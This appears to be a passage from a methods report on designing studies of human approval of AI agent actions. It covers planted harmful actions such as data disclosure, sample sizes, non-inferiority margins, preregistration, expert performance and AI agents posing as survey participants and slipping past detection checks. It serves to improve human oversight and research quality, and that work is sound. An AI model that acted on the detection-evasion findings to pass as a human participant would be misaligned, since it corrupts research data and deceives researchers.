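None of these figures includes the uncertainty that comes from testing only a sample of actions. Suppose the summary lowers the rate of harmful approvals by an average of 8.3 percentage points, but the reduction varies between actions, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If everyone judges the same six actions, the 95% interval will extend at least 8 points either side of the estimate, however many people take part. With 24 actions, that minimum falls to 4 points.

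Participants don't have to see every action. A researcher could write 40 planted actions and show each person six at random. The 40 should cover the main kinds of harm, such as disclosing data, deleting files and spending money, with several examples of each. The game had three familiar-looking scripts that hid an attack, and players missed them 65%, 48% and 45% of the time. Players made 9,482 decisions about these scripts, but results from only three scripts give little evidence of how often players would miss others.

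Each planted action should also have a nearly identical harmless version, as the invoice email does. Otherwise, the harmful actions might differ from the harmless ones in some irrelevant way, such as having longer file names, and participants could learn to spot that difference instead of the harm.

### When each person provides one decision

A hidden planted action usually yields one useful decision per person, so comparing two prompts would take about 460 people per group, or 920 in all. If each person answered prompts for half an hour, the study would take 460 hours of participants' time. The study with six harmful decisions per person would need 306 people across two groups. It would take about 100 hours if each session lasted 20 minutes, as Hossain and colleagues' sessions did.

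The number of people needed also depends on the starting catch rate. If people catch 13.6% of planted actions, as Anthropic's testers did, detecting an increase to 20% would take about 530 people per group.

Showing everyone the same planted action makes the results simple to describe, but it gives the study a sample of only one action. Writing 40 actions and assigning them at random takes little extra work, and in a study of 920 people it gives 23 people per action. Because each person makes only one decision, the researcher can't tell a careless person from an unlucky one, so this design is poor for studying individual differences.

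### Showing that harmless approvals did not suffer

A new prompt should stop harmful actions without making people refuse many more harmless ones. Researchers sometimes report "no significant difference" in approvals of harmless actions as evidence that a prompt meets the second requirement. In a small study, that result may only mean that the data are too imprecise to reveal a difference.

A non-inferiority test requires more. Before collecting data, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest acceptable loss. The new prompt passes only if the whole confidence interval for the loss is below that margin. Hossain and colleagues found that people approved harmless actions 1.7 points less often with the summary than with the log, but the interval ran from 10.9 points less often to 7.5 points more often. They therefore say they can't claim the loss is under five points.

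Among the participants assigned at random in Yan's study, the rules group completed 3.8 points more of the necessary actions than the group that decided on every action (interval 0.0 to 7.6). This result would have satisfied a five-point margin, but Yan hadn't set one in advance and so didn't claim that the designs were equivalent. A margin chosen after seeing the results proves little, because anyone can choose one that the results satisfy.

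Showing that a loss is smaller than a set margin can take more people than detecting an improvement. If people approve 87% of harmless actions with both prompts, showing that any loss is under five percentage points takes about 710 independent decisions per group. With six harmless decisions per person and the same assumed correlation, the study needs 237 people per group, compared with 153 to detect the fall in harmful approvals. If the new prompt actually lowers approval of harmless actions by 1.7 points, it needs about 540 per group.

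A five-point margin may also be too wide. At that margin, an accountant who answers 50 prompts a day would wrongly refuse two or three more of them. A one-point margin would be more reassuring, but it requires 25 times as many decisions, which only a company with many users could easily collect.

### Decisions to make in advance

Preregistration means publishing a study's plan before collecting the data. It matters for approval studies because researchers have many reasonable choices that can change the result. They can exclude people who refused everything or who guessed the study's purpose, or decide that a harmful action was welcome after all. For example, removing the airport call from Yan's list of overreach noticeably raises d′.

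Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis, which they call exploratory. Yan preregistered the main outcomes, exclusions and types of model, but not the analysis of why so much overreach went ahead. Its finding that users themselves approved most of the overreach is therefore a good reason for another study but does not confirm a prediction. A plan for the invoice study should also list every planted action with its label, say when recruitment will stop, and set the margin for harmless approvals.

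Random assignment should continue until recruitment ends. In Yan's rules group, only 16 randomly assigned people remained after exclusions, and the other 19 were recruited later for that group alone. People who sign up later may differ from those who sign up first, and random assignment can't balance that difference when the later people all join one group. The risk here was small because recruitment took only two days and the randomly assigned participants gave a similar result. A simple precaution is to assign people in small batches, split equally among the groups, so that no group falls far behind.

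### Do experts do better?

Advanced programmers did much better than beginners in the silent-defect study, though both groups were small. *Are You Sure?* reports the opposite and calls it the "Expert's Paradox". In the basic condition, participants with advanced technical expertise noticed something wrong in 6.8% of tasks, compared with 9.6% for other participants. In one coding scenario, none of the experts noticed anything wrong, while 8.1% of the others did.

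The evidence for the paradox is weak. Experts did worse in all three warning conditions, but the published percentages imply totals of 44 out of 357 tasks for experts (12.3%) and 84 out of 552 for everyone else (15.2%), a gap that chance could easily produce. The coding result may depend on very few people, since 8.1% could be three people out of 37.

The two findings could both be right, because skill may help little when people aren't looking for a problem. Participants in the silent-defect study knew that code could pass the checks and still be wrong, and to succeed they had to find and repair the defect, both of which required programming skill. In *Are You Sure?*, nobody had asked participants to look for attacks, and they only had to report something unusual afterwards.

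Experts may also be less likely to report ordinary AI mistakes as unusual. Nobody measured the real rates of false reports, but if 2% of experts and 6% of other people would have reported something after honest sessions, correcting for this would leave experts slightly ahead, at 10.5% to 9.8%.

Researchers should recruit the people whose decisions they want to understand. If a product serves both beginners and experts, the study should include enough of each and assign each group to prompts separately, so that one prompt doesn't get most of the experts. Finding out whether a prompt helps one group more than the other requires more people. Detecting an 8.3-point difference between the two groups' benefits takes about four times as many people as detecting an 8.3-point benefit overall.

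### When an AI answers the questions

Online recruitment makes large samples affordable, but participants can now ask an AI for the answers. In a prediction task, someone can paste the approval prompt into a chatbot and submit an excellent account of what the action would do without understanding the action.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for signs of AI use in a survey of 250 people about drones and privacy. They suspected it when someone copied survey text and pasted a longer passage from elsewhere, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. In otherwise identical surveys, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm who had used AI.

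Of the flagged participants, 67.4% answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. Chatbots answered the question correctly, so Xu and Malkin think some people used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. But 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from Mechanical Turk, so the gap may partly reflect the platform. In the invoice study, a participant deserves a closer look if they explain perfectly in writing what the auditor will receive but then pick "the invoice totals and nothing else".

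Other participants may have an AI complete the whole study. Westwood (2025) built an AI system that completed surveys by itself with coherent, plausible answers (*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*). Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that this work overstated the danger. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

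Estimates of how often AI agents answer online surveys vary. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It detected AI agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in at most 1% elsewhere, and found that differences in the quality of human answers mattered more. Two of its authors work for Prolific, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed their AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

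Even a modest share of AI answers can distort a comparison between prompts. If an AI gives the same answers whichever prompt it sees, the measured difference between prompts shrinks. With 10% of answers from AI, a study needs about 1.2 times as many participants to detect the same true difference, and with 41% it needs almost three times as many. AI answers could also favour the wrong prompt. An AI can read a long log without getting bored, so researchers might conclude that the log works as well as a short summary when this is true only for AI.

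Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine AI agents complete a survey 40 times each. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught all nine. Some agents ran on a researcher's own computer for the cost of electricity. Written answers separated agents from people best, which is another reason to include a free-text question. They may work less well in a study of proposed actions, because the survey asked for personal associations with AI, and correct descriptions of the same email will probably look more alike, whoever writes them. Newer models may also be harder to detect than those in the test, which included GPT-4o.

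When Xu and Malkin blocked copy and paste for participants on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell, but 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. It seems better to allow pasting and record it. Politely asking participants not to use AI may also help. On Prolific, the researchers flagged none of the 50 people they had asked and four of the 50 they had not, but these numbers are too small to be sure.

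The most reliable safeguard against participants using AI is to watch some of them work, in a laboratory or on a video call with a shared screen. If the watched participants score much lower on the prediction task than unsupervised participants from the same platform, a likely explanation is that the unsupervised participants used AI. Being watched may also make people more careful, which would raise their scores and hide part of the gap.

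Researchers should let participants get help from AI only when studying how well users who seek such help are protected. For example, a programmer who doesn't recognise a command may ask a chatbot what it does before approving it. Researchers should record when participants ask for help and report their scores separately from those of people who worked alone.
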